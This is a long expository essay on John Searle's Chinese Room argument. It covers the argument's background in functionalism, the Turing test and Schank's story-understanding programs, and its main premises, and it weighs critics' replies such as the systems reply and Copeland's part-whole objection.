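# Searle's Chinese Room and whether machine intelligence requires a mind

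## What Searle was arguing against

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, about whether a computer can understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book for matching symbols, without knowing a word of the language. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. The argument is among the best-known in recent philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. It drew critics at once, and the journal that published it printed comments by 27 researchers alongside it. Searle later went further and argued that computers literally have no intelligence, motives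 or agency. Some critics of this later argument compare intelligence to flight, since aeroplanes can fly without being birds.

Searle was arguing against a view of the mind that developed alongside the computer, and stating that view requires a few technical terms.

### Programs, symbols and meanings

A program is a list of instructions that fixes, step by step, what to do. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of the theory of computing, gave a domestic example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A mother wants her son Tommy to stop at the cobbler's before school each morning until her shoes are ready. She could ask him every day, or she could put up a notice in the hall that tells him to stop there, and to destroy the notice once he comes back with the shoes. The notice is a small program, with a step to repeat and a condition for stopping.

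A physical system implements a program when it actually runs the program, so that its causal steps follow the program's steps. Tommy implements the notice when he reads it, walks to the cobbler's and finally tears it up. A notice in an empty house implements nothing. Tommy's sister could implement the notice as well as he could.

Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human computer, which was then still a job. The human computer worked on paper and had to follow a book of rules. In the machine, a store replaces the paper and the book, an executive unit carries out the individual operations, and a control ensures that the instructions are followed in the right order. A digital computer does not have to be electrical. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, would have used wheels and cards. Turing held that all digital computers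 are in a sense equivalent, since any one of them can do the work of any other if it has enough storage and speed.

Syntax is the form of symbols, together with the rules for manipulating them by form alone. Semantics is what symbols mean or refer to. A traveller who reads no Greek can still match the word on her ticket to the word on the front of a bus, but a passenger who reads Greek also knows that the word names a port. When Searle called a computer's operations "formal", he meant that they go by the shapes of symbols, as the traveller's matching does.

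The last of these terms, intentionality, is the property of being about something. The word often confuses people at first because it has little to do with intending. The belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather. Desires and fears have it too, but a vague anxiety with no object does not.

### The mind as a program

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. The usual comparison is with a doorstop, since anything that holds a door open is one, whether it is a rubber wedge or a dictionary. Block writes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists take pain to be a functional state, just as physicalists take it to be a physical state. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever state injury causes that in turn causes wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop.

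Stated that simply, the view attributes mental states to too many things. The philosopher Ned Block, quoted in a University of Notre Dame handout, remarked that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" whose states had the right causes and effects, but which felt nothing. Functionalists answer that the real role of pain is far more complicated. A strong point in their favour is that if pain were simply a state of human nerve tissue, an alien with a different physiology could not be in pain however badly it was hurt, which seems wrong.

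Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the relevant causal roles are computations. A customer can add up a shopping bill with a pencil, a shopkeeper with an abacus and a till with a chip, and all of them are adding because each goes through steps that fit the rules of addition. Computationalists hold that thinking works the same way, so a machine that went through the same steps as a brain would also think. Critics soon noticed that, on this view, the machine need not look like something that could have a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a computer built from buckets of water.

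### Turing's test

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he replaced it with a question about a game. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that looks and voice don't affect the result. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

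In the simpler version that became famous, a computer passes the test if it can be mistaken for a human in written conversation, and a computer that passes counts as intelligent. Turing was a little more careful. He conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, so it could think and still fail the test. He called this objection very strong, but thought it would not matter once a machine had passed.

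Still, Turing did use the word "criterion", and he thought that passing would show a good deal. He compared the game to the *viva voce*, the oral examination teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He doubted that a sceptic would dismiss a sonnet-writing machine as an easy contrivance if it could also defend its choice of words, explaining why "a spring day" would not scan and why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

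The Turing test measures behavioural intelligence, which is intelligence judged only by what a system does or would do. Searle called the test "unashamedly behavioristic". Behaviourism is the doctrine that having a mind is a matter of behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The charge fits the popular version of the test well enough, but it is somewhat harsh on Turing, who wrote that he did not deny the mystery of consciousness and only doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

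### Schank's restaurant stories

By the late 1970s some researchers were claiming that their programs already understood English. Searle picked his example from the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale because he knew it best.

People who tell a story leave most of it out, and their listeners fill the gaps. Schank and his colleague Robert Abelson proposed that listeners do this with scripts, which are stored outlines of routine situations. Bower et al. (1979) give examples such as riding a bus and visiting a dentist. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course slides, lists seven steps in a simple restaurant script: go to a restaurant, be seated, read the menu, order, eat, pay, and leave.

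The Yale group's program SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, fitted stories to such a script. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes a session about a man named John, who goes to a restaurant, orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and departs. The story never says that he ate. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster". It had matched the story's sentences to steps of the script and filled in the steps between them, so its record included him eating the lobster.

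SAM answered "why" questions by a kind of look-up. The script's main goal was eating, and one level down was a row of subgoals such as being seated, ordering and paying. Acts such as getting a menu were on a lower level, and SAM explained them by going to the next subgoal in the row. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, SAM replied that this was so he could order. It needed only to move one place in a diagram to produce this correct answer.

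Searle illustrates this with two stories. In the first, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, anyone will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, though neither story includes that detail. Schank's programs could give such answers too. In a session from the Pittsburgh slides that is very close to Searle's first story, SAM answered that John did not eat his hamburger because it was overdone.

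Schank's programs were narrow. Lehnert admitted that SAM could not explain why John ordered a hamburger in particular, because the reason lay outside the script, and that recognising when an event was unusual was a problem far from solved. A related program, FRUMP, processed the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere" and reported an earthquake. Failures like these suited the argument of Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, who had maintained since 1965 that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life. Searle did not rely on such failures. He wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs, and he was willing to suppose a program whose answers nobody could tell from a native speaker's.

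It is not entirely clear how much the Yale group claimed for SAM. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), Schank and Abelson described it as capable of using scripts "to understand". In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they added that if scripts were the basic elements of all stories, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge. Lehnert wrote more cautiously that SAM "models processes in story understanding". An engineer can use "understand" as shorthand for getting the answers right, and Searle noted that he was not saying Schank himself was committed to anything more. He attributed the claim of literal understanding to "partisans of strong AI".

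### Strong and weak AI

Searle coined the term "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. A psychologist who writes her theory of memory as a program has to make the theory precise, and can then run the program to see whether it predicts what people remember. She can do this without believing that the computer remembers anything.

Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. In Searle's words, such a computer "really is a mind". Searle rejected what this view implies about Schank's work, both that the machine understands the story about the hamburger and that its program explains how people understand it.

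Many people now use "strong AI" for machines as capable as human beings, which causes a lot of confusion because Searle's distinction is about understanding, not capability. On his view, a program might outdo every human at every task without understanding anything, while a program that could handle only restaurants would be a case of strong AI if it really understood restaurants.

Some prominent researchers held something like the strong view. Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, who had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. He also cited John McCarthy, who gave the field its name and who wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Few functionalists would have chosen the thermostat as an example. But computationalism implies something close to strong AI, because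 if having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations, then anything that carries them out has a mind. Searle summarized the idea as "mind is to brain as program is to hardware".

Searle was arguing against the idea that the right program is enough for a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, at least in the 1980 article, and he did not hold that only human beings can have minds. He thought it natural to attribute mental states to apes and dogs, counted the brain as a machine, and accepted that an artificial machine with causal powers equal to a brain's could think.

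### Earlier thought experiments

Others before Searle had imagined looking inside a thinking machine and finding no thought there. In the *Monadology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that no mechanism could account for the mind. Searle didn't want to go that far, because a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find an explanation either, and he was sure that brains produce minds.

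Later versions replaced the parts with people. In Dneprov's Soviet short story *The Game* (1961), fourteen hundred young mathematicians spend hours in a stadium adding binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day their professor reveals that they were acting as the parts of a computer and had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knew. The professor takes this to prove that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. One of the mathematicians objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts either. The professor replies with a joke about "machine superthoughts" hanging in the air, which does little to answer the objection.

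The best-known thought experiment about a crowd acting as a mind is in *The China Brain*, an abridged version of Block's (1978) paper on functionalism. Block imagined giving a billion people in China two-way radios that connected them to one another and to an artificial body. Each person would do the simple job of a small part of a mind, and for an hour the whole system would have the same functional organisation as a human being. A functionalist has to say that this system has a mind. Block doubted that it had any mental states, and especially that it felt like anything to be that system. He admitted that intuition is a suspect guide here, since a lump of grey tissue does not look capable of feeling either. But he replied that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, and we have no such knowledge about nations with radios.

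In the stadium and in Block's China, each person does a tiny share of the work, so nobody can report on the whole. Turing's older example, a 1948 "paper machine" for chess, avoids this problem. It is a program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. The operator looks up each move in the instructions and writes down a string such as "N–QB7", without needing to know the rules of chess or even that the strings are chess moves. Because one person carries out every step, we can ask him afterwards whether he knows how to play. Searle's scenario has the same form, with Schank's stories in place of chess and Chinese in place of the notation.

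## The Chinese Room and the argument from symbols to meaning

Searle thought that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if your own mind worked on the theory's principles. According to strong AI, a computer can understand a story by running the right program. So Searle imagined running such a program himself, on a story in a language he could not read.

### Inside the room

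Searle knew so little Chinese that he doubted he could tell it from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. He imagines being alone in a locked room while people outside pass him Chinese writing in three batches. The first batch comes without rules. The second comes with rules in English, which he understands, for matching its symbols with symbols in the first. The third comes with more English rules, which he uses to match its symbols with those in the other two and work out which Chinese symbols to pass back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone.

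Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch of symbols "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he passes back "answers" and the English rules "the program". So the room has the same parts as SAM, the Yale program that used a stored outline of a restaurant visit to fill gaps in restaurant stories. Searle then supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that readers can't tell his answers from a native speaker's.

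The people outside also pass in stories and questions in English, which he answers in English without a rule book. To them, both sets of answers are equally good. But he answers the English questions by understanding the words, so when someone asks about a hamburger that arrived burned to a crisp, he can think about the hamburger. In Chinese he relies only on the shapes of the symbols. Since the same man gives both sets of answers, slowness or inattention can't explain why he understands only the English.

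Later versions are simpler. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, a 1990 article for *Scientific American*, Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of symbols and a single rule book. Someone passes in a question asking what his favourite colour is, and by following the rules he replies that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot. He has no idea that the conversation is about colours.

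Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories better in English than in French, and better in French than in German. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the computer understood nothing either.

### A rule book with four rules

A rule book that could fool native speakers would be enormous, but a very small one is enough to show how shapes alone can produce a correct answer. Suppose that the man has two slips of paper. On the story slip is 汉堡焦了。他生气地走了。 On the question slip is 他吃汉堡了吗？ His rules are these:

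1. Look for 吃 on the question slip. If it is not there, go to rule 4.
2. Look for 焦 on the story slip. If it is there, write 没吃 and stop.
3. If 焦 is not there, write 吃了 and stop.
4. Write 不知道 and stop.

The man finds that the second character on the question slip is 吃, so he goes on to rule 2. He finds that the third character on the story slip is 焦, so he writes 没吃 and stops. A reader who knows no Chinese can check each step.

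In English, the story is "The hamburger was burnt. He left angrily." The question is whether he ate the hamburger, and the man has answered that he didn't. If the story slip is instead 汉堡很好。他高兴地付了钱。 ("The hamburger was very good. He paid happily."), the man looks for 焦 ("burnt"), doesn't find it and writes 吃了 ("He ate it"). If the question is about paying, it won't contain 吃 ("eat"), and the man will write the Chinese for "I don't know."

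These rules are easy to defeat. In a story about a man who burnt his toast and then enjoyed a hamburger, 焦 would appear in the wrong place and the answer would be wrong. The programmers could add rules for toast and everything else that might burn. Searle can accept any number of these additions, because each new rule would still be about the shapes of the symbols.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow argument, which stays close to the story of the room, from Searle's wider claims about meaning. The narrow argument has two premises:

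1. If strong AI is true, there is some program P such that anything that runs P thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. For any program P, the man in the room could run P without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The logic is sound. Strong AI is the claim that there is some program P such that anything that runs P understands, or ∃P ∀x (x runs P → x understands). Its negation is that every program can be run by something that doesn't understand, or ∀P ∃x (x runs P ∧ x does not understand). The man is that x, whichever program we choose. This is why Searle insisted that the details of Schank's programs didn't matter. If he had shown only that the man could run SAM without understanding, a supporter of strong AI could have agreed and waited for a better program.

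The word "thereby" also matters. A Chinese speaker who followed the rules in the room would understand the stories, but only because she already knew Chinese.

The second premise claims only that someone could run the program by hand in principle, since no actual person could run one of this size. Searle thought this was enough because supporters of strong AI, as he described them in 1990, hold that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because thinking is nothing more than running the program. A single possible exception would refute that claim. The exception has to be a real possibility, though, and according to the encyclopedia, some critics reject the assumption that any system can run any program.

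Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Some critics distrust our intuition about what the man understands. Many others accept that he doesn't understand Chinese but hold that the whole system, of which he is only a part, does. The first premise leaves room for that reply, since it is about whatever runs the program. Schank himself was inconsistent about what does the understanding. According to the encyclopedia, the title of a 1978 paper of his attributes understanding to the computer, while the body attributes it to the program.

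Searle had a weaker case against strong AI's other claim, that the program explains how people understand stories. The room is meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, but running one might still be necessary, or be part of what happens when a person reads English. Searle called this "an empirical possibility" and admitted that he had not shown it to be false, though he thought nobody had given any reason to believe it.

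### The 1984 argument

The story of the room doesn't explain why the man fails to understand. Searle's explanation was that symbols and rules for moving them about can never add up to meaning, and he later turned this into an argument that makes no mention of a room. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, the second of his Reith Lectures for BBC radio, presented it in numbered steps. With the steps that matter here put in a convenient order, it runs:

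1. Programs are formal: their syntax defines them entirely.
2. Minds have contents: their states are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore no program is sufficient, by itself, to give a system a mind.

Searle regarded the first premise as true by definition, the second as an obvious fact and the third as a conceptual truth. If he was right, the conclusion holds for every computer anyone will ever build, and he said that the refutation did not depend on any particular stage of technology. He also said that nearly everyone in the dispute accepted the premises, which overstated the agreement.

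Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, showed how the steps fit together with the example of a machine that thinks about Vienna. A thought about Vienna has a meaning, so if the right program were enough to produce one, the programming alone would have to make some state inside the machine be about Vienna. But programming only sets up relations between the machine's inner states, so that one follows another according to rules, and this gives the states a syntax. If no amount of syntax is enough to make a state be about anything, the programming alone can't make one be about Vienna.

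The room's relation to this argument is not entirely clear. In the 1984 lecture, Searle said the story was meant to remind us of something we already knew. In 1990 he said the room had demonstrated the third premise, but a few lines later he said the premise was at one level true by definition, in which case it needs no demonstration. Melnyk suspected that Searle may only ever have meant the room as a vivid dramatization of the general argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the room is usually understood to support the third premise. If so, doubts about the room are also doubts about the general argument.

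### Recipes, cakes and running programs

Searle's reason for the first premise is that a program is the same program whatever it runs on. Under a typical rule, when the machine is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol, it erases the symbol or prints another, then enters a new state. The rule doesn't depend on what the symbols stand for, or on whether the machine is made of silicon or, in Searle's favourite example, old beer cans powered by windmills. If you type in "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer will print "4", but in Searle's view it has no idea that "4" means four.

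The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), replied with a parody:

1. A recipe is purely a matter of syntax.
2. No amount of syntax is enough to make something crumbly.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The conclusion is absurd. A recipe is text and has no crumbs, but a cook who follows it produces something that does. The argument ignores this step, and Chalmers thinks Searle's argument has the same flaw. A program is an abstract object, and nobody supposes it has a mind. Supporters of strong AI attribute a mind to a computer running the program, a physical thing in which one event causes another.

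The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) similarly argued in *Fast Thinking* that a program nobody is running can't cause anything, or even add two and two. He suspected that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they confuse it with this trivial truth. But he took Searle himself to mean that even a running program could not produce a mind purely by being a certain kind of program, and he disagreed. To program an object is to change which of its states lead to which others, and Dennett held that this sort of change could give something a mind.

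Searle argued in 1980 that a running program has only one causal power of its own, the power to produce the next stage of the program. The machine running it will have other powers, but we can always run the same program on something that lacks them. His examples included water pipes, wind machines, and a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described in detail. If the program alone were enough for understanding, the stones and paper would understand Chinese. If they don't, then any machine that does understand must do so partly because of what it is made of.

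This answer exposes a weakness in the parody. A recipe lists flour and butter, which account for much of a cake's crumbliness. If a cook followed the same steps with modelling clay, the result would not be a cake. A program doesn't specify the materials that must carry it out, and supporters of machine intelligence usually count this as a merit.

Chalmers would say that minds differ from cakes in this respect, because a mind depends on the pattern of causes and effects in a system, and a running program of the right kind reproduces that pattern in any material. He also foresaw that Searle might call even a running program syntactic because its formal properties determine what it does next. But this stretches the word "syntax" to cover a working machine. Chalmers wrote that it is plausible that marks on paper have no meaning in themselves, but much less clear that a causal process with a formal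 description can't give rise to a mind.

I think this is the most serious problem with the 1984 argument.

If "syntax" means marks on paper, the third premise is hard to deny, but the first premise doesn't cover a running computer, which is more than marks on paper. If "syntax" means any process that works by form, a running program counts as syntax, but then the third premise is what is in dispute.

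Other critics attack the first premise. Dennett pointed out that courts were struggling to decide whether two programs with different code count as the same program if they do the same job in the world. A program is not purely formal if its identity depends partly on how a machine embodies it. Melnyk objected that Searle relies on one account of what a program is without defending it. On that account, a program is a set of rules such as "if in state S1 with input I1, go to state S2 and give output O1", and a machine runs the program if its physical states follow, or would follow, one another in the matching order. Melnyk conceded that the argument is probably sound if every program is like this.

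The philosopher Georges Rey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argued that being able to specify a program's symbols without mentioning their meaning doesn't show that they have none. Similarly, books are still about something when a librarian shelves them by height.

### Whether symbols can get meaning from one another

Few people would reject the second premise. Searle's examples are thinking about Kansas City, wishing for a cold beer and wondering whether interest rates will fall, all of which are plainly about something. Dennett rejected the premise only in the sense Searle gave it. Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, the aboutness that a state has in itself, from derived intentionality, which a thing has only because minds interpret or use it. Dennett held that all intentionality is derived, even in human beings.

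Searle needed this distinction to answer an early objection. Some critics said that the symbols in the room have meaning whether or not the man knows it, because they are Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle replied that this meaning is derived. It depends on the Chinese speakers outside, and the man's shuffling of symbols adds nothing to it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Melnyk supported with two examples. In the first, you could learn all the syntax of Russian, including which strings of words are grammatical, without knowing what a single word meant. You would have to trust your teacher that it was a language at all. This shows that knowing the syntax is not the same as knowing the meaning, but the syntax might still determine the meaning in some way that a learner can't work out. Melnyk's second example is meant to rule this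 out. In formal logic, a letter such as F can stand for "is a fish" in one exercise and "is French" in the next while the rules for using it stay the same, so those rules can't determine what it means.

The symbols in the four-rule book can be reinterpreted in the same way. Suppose 汉堡 means "the bridge", 焦 means "closed" and 吃 means "cross", while the other words keep their meanings. In the first story, the bridge was closed and he left angrily, and the man in the room correctly answers, "He didn't cross it." In the second, the bridge was very good and he paid happily, presumably a toll, and the man in the room answers, "He crossed it." The rules work equally well for hamburgers and for bridges, so nothing in them makes the symbols be about hamburgers.

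Supporters of conceptual role semantics would say the rule book is too small. They hold that the meaning of a symbol or mental state is its role in a whole system, defined by its connections with the system's other symbols or states. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a computer state that represents "kiwi" because it has links to "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. "Flightless" might in turn get its content from a negation attached to "capable of airborne self-propulsion", and so on through a vast network. A network that large is much harder to reinterpret as being about a different subject. If the rule book also connected 汉堡 with beef, bread, hunger and mustard, the story about the bridge would soon stop making sense.

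In *Syntactic Semantics*, William Rapaport argued against Searle that syntax is sufficient for semantics. Semantics is usually defined as the study of how symbols relate to what they mean. Rapaport proposed counting the meanings as symbols inside the system too, so that the relation between a word and its meaning is a relation between symbols, and therefore a matter of syntax.

Rapaport also argued that all other understanding rests on what he called syntactic understanding, which is understanding a system in its own terms by knowing how its parts relate to one another. We understand one thing in terms of another, as a student understands a Latin word through an English one. If she had to understand every language through a further one, she would never understand anything, so at some point there has to be a system that she understands in its own terms. Rapaport held that understanding depends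 on how things are from the inside and doesn't require an outsider's view of how symbols match up with the world.

Searle's general answer to both theories was that a person could follow whatever formal principles we put into a computer without understanding anything. If the programmers added the whole kiwi network to the rule book, the man would go from "kiwi" to "bird" to "flightless" by matching one Chinese shape with another, without knowing that any of the shapes had to do with birds. In Searle's words, "All the computer has is more symbols." Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, defended Searle against Rapaport's earlier "Korean Room" argument. Jahren devised a thought experiment like Searle's that met Rapaport's specifications for an AI system, and concluded that Rapaport's arguments seem convincing only to someone who already accepts the foundations of strong AI.

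That charge has some merit. Counting meanings as symbols inside the system assumes that a meaning can be a symbol, which Searle denies. Many philosophers who think Searle was wrong about computers would still say that a concept of kiwis needs some causal connection with actual kiwis, which no network of symbols can supply by itself.

But Searle's answer also has a gap. Even if the states in the network have meaning, as conceptual role semantics holds, a man who works the network by hand need not learn what they mean. Dennett accused Searle of conflating two claims, that syntax can't produce meaning and that syntax can't produce consciousness of meaning. The man's ignorance is evidence for the second claim, but it is evidence for the first only if meaning requires someone who is, or could be, aware of it. Searle believed something like this, but he didn't include it among his premises.

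Defining syntax and semantics as distinct does not show that syntax is insufficient for meaning, because two notions can be distinct even though one guarantees the other. Having three straight sides and having three angles are different notions, but any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles. Searle allowed that people might define "syntax" and "semantics" differently, and said that his point was the distinction between formal elements, which have no meaning in themselves, and phenomena that do. That distinction does not settle whether some very complicated syntax guarantees meaning. Answering that requires a theory of meaning, and Searle's opponents have at least offered some.

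### What the argument leaves open

In 1984 Searle asked whether anything could think solely because it was running the right program. He was often taken to have argued that machines can't think, but in 1990 he listed several things he had not tried to prove, including that a computer can't think. In a trivial sense, he said, anything is a digital computer, since we can describe it as running some program. The pen on his desk, for example, runs the program "Stay there." Brains are computers in this sense too, and they think. He later developed this view of computation into the claim that it exists only relative to an observer.

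He also left open whether anything other than a living brain can think. For all we know, he wrote, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He imagined Martians who clearly had mental states but turned out to have only green slime in their heads. To deal with such cases, he added the premise that brains cause minds, and concluded that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. A diesel engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine needs at least as much power, but it can work quite differently. Similarly, the slime would need only the power to produce a mind, and would not have to work the way a brain does.

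The argument sets no limit on how intelligently a computer can behave, so a program that writes excellent Chinese is not evidence against it. In the 1984 lecture, Searle expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour.

Finally, the argument doesn't show that any particular computer lacks understanding. In a 1992 restatement that Shaffer (2009) quotes, Searle wrote that formal syntax "does not by itself guarantee the presence of mental contents". A machine could have such contents because of something other than its program. Searle went further in 1980, when he concluded that Schank's computer understood nothing, on the grounds that it had nothing he lacked in the room. That may well have been true of a 1970s computer, but it is a claim about a particular machine, and the formal nature of programs is not enough to establish it.

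## Whether something other than the man understands Chinese

Most of Searle's critics accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese. But the room also contains a rule book, Chinese symbols and a lot of scratch paper on which he keeps track of his work. Many critics think his ignorance does not settle the question because something other than the man might understand Chinese, though they disagree about what.

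### The man as a processor

Searle gave the name "systems reply" to the objection he met most often. According to this reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the symbols and the notes. The reply compares him to a computer's processor, which carries out instructions one at a time and which nobody expects to understand the text it handles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Block, Dennett, Rey and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the reply's many supporters. Kurzweil held that a system that appeared able to understand Chinese would have to understand it.

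Searle wrote that he was embarrassed to have to answer the claim that the man and some "bits of paper" together might understand Chinese. He could not see how they could if the man alone doesn't, and he thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology would find the idea plausible.

The phrase "bits of paper" makes the system sound small. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to correct that impression in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, after Searle used the Chinese Room in a review of a book by Kurzweil. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) estimated that a person working by hand would need about 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He described the man as a cog in a vast paper machine. If the machine understands anything, its understanding is in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, so we should not expect to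 find it in the man's brain.

Moravec's figures are a good reason to distrust a mental picture of one man with a notepad. They don't show that the paper understands anything, since a very large pile of notes might understand as little as a small one. Moravec also argued that a machine could have an inner life. Observers attribute beliefs and feelings to people, and people can make such attributions themselves. A machine with the same ability could attribute beliefs and feelings to itself, and Moravec thought this would give it an inner life that did not depend on any observer. But attributing a belief to someone already seems to be a mental act, and Searle would say that a machine that prints "I believe it is raining" has only produced more symbols.

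Searle also saw only one reason to think the system understood Chinese, which was that it took in Chinese questions, ran a program and produced good answers. He argued that a stomach also has inputs and outputs and, at some level of description, runs a program, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. He considered the objection that a stomach processes food while the room processes information. He replied that the Chinese is not information to the man in the room either, only to the people outside, who could also treat the stomach's contents as information if they wanted to.

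Searle's comparison with the stomach is a little unfair, since a stomach can't answer questions. It works against anyone who thinks that every process with an input, an output and a program is a mind. But a supporter of the systems reply can say that only very special programs produce understanding, and that a program for fluent Chinese is a much better candidate than digestion. Searle would then ask why fluent answers should count as evidence of understanding, when the room was meant to show that they can occur without it.

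### Memorising the rule book

Searle's main answer was to imagine the whole system inside the man, who memorises the rules and all the Chinese symbols and does every calculation in his head. He no longer needs the paper or the room, so no part of the system is outside him. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either, "because the system is just a part of him".

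The four-rule book from the previous section is short enough for a man to memorise. When he sees 焦 on the story slip and 吃 on the question slip, he writes 没吃 from memory. If a friend then asks him in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he will say that he didn't know the story had a hamburger in it, even though he has just answered the same question correctly in Chinese.

Some of Searle's opponents responded that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle thought they were not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is really just part of the English one, because the man carries out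 its work by following rules in English.

This describes what the man knows about the symbols while he follows the rules. Searle's opponents were talking about a subsystem that might know things the man doesn't, and Searle gave no separate reason to think its knowledge must be as limited as the man's. He did reasonably object to their argument that the subsystem must understand Chinese because it passes the Turing test. That argument assumes the test is a good one, which the room was supposed to put in doubt.

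### Inferring from the part to the whole

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland agreed with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, since its supporters simply assert that the system understands. Copeland's own objection, which doesn't rely on that assertion, is that Searle's conclusion about the system doesn't follow from his premise about the man. In Copeland's parody of the argument, we are asked to infer that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea from the fact that its cleaner never has.

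The memorisation answer is an attempt to repair this inference. Copeland showed that it needs two further premises:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. If the man can't do something, no part of him can do it.

The argument is valid with these premises added. Copeland called the general form of the second premise the "Part-Of" principle and pointed out that Searle never defends it.

Copeland also offered a counterexample in which researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without damaging any of his abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. Wires connect that area to a keyboard and a screen, and the man watches as formulas that mean nothing to him go in and proofs come out. Part of the man can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

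Searle could answer that the kidnapped man can now prove theorems, even though he denies it. But if we can disregard that denial, it is hard to see why we should believe the man in the room when he says he understands no Chinese, and Searle's argument relies completely on our believing him.

A better answer for Searle would be that proving theorems differs from understanding. A pocket calculator adds without understanding numbers, and the imprinted brain tissue might likewise prove theorems without understanding them. The example would then show only the obvious point that a part can do things that the whole person can't. Copeland thought that an exception for words like "understand" was unpromising. He noted that Searle was happy to say that his brain understands English, so Searle could hardly insist that only whole people understand things. In a later paper, according to the encyclopedia,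 Copeland gave the more ordinary example of modules in our brains that solve the tensor equations that allow us to catch cricket balls, though few cricketers could solve them on paper.

Neither example includes a part that clearly understands something its owner doesn't, and any example that did would be controversial for the same reasons as the room itself. But Copeland doesn't need such an example, because Searle is the one claiming to have refuted strong AI. Searle therefore has to give a reason to believe the "Part-Of" principle for understanding, and he has not given one.

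### Two minds in one head

Other critics questioned whether the man becomes the system when he memorises it. According to the encyclopedia, Block and the philosopher David Cole argued that the result would be more like multiple personality. One person in the man's head would speak only English, and the other only Chinese. If we asked in English whether anyone in there understands Chinese, the English speaker would answer, but he is not the one who would understand it.

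The American philosopher John Haugeland explained the mistake as a confusion of levels. Searle meant to imagine his own mind working as the theory says, but in the memorised version he imagines using his mind to carry out the operations that are supposed to make up *another* mind. Searle implements that other mind, so Haugeland thought it irrelevant whether Searle understands what it understands.

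In an email debate published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), the computer scientist Donald Perlis gave an example of such levels. Someone could follow rules for changing dots in an image and sending commands to a motor without knowing that the result was a game of chess, perhaps a brilliant one. Perlis thought nobody would deny that a game was going on, although the person following the rules was not playing it in any interesting sense.

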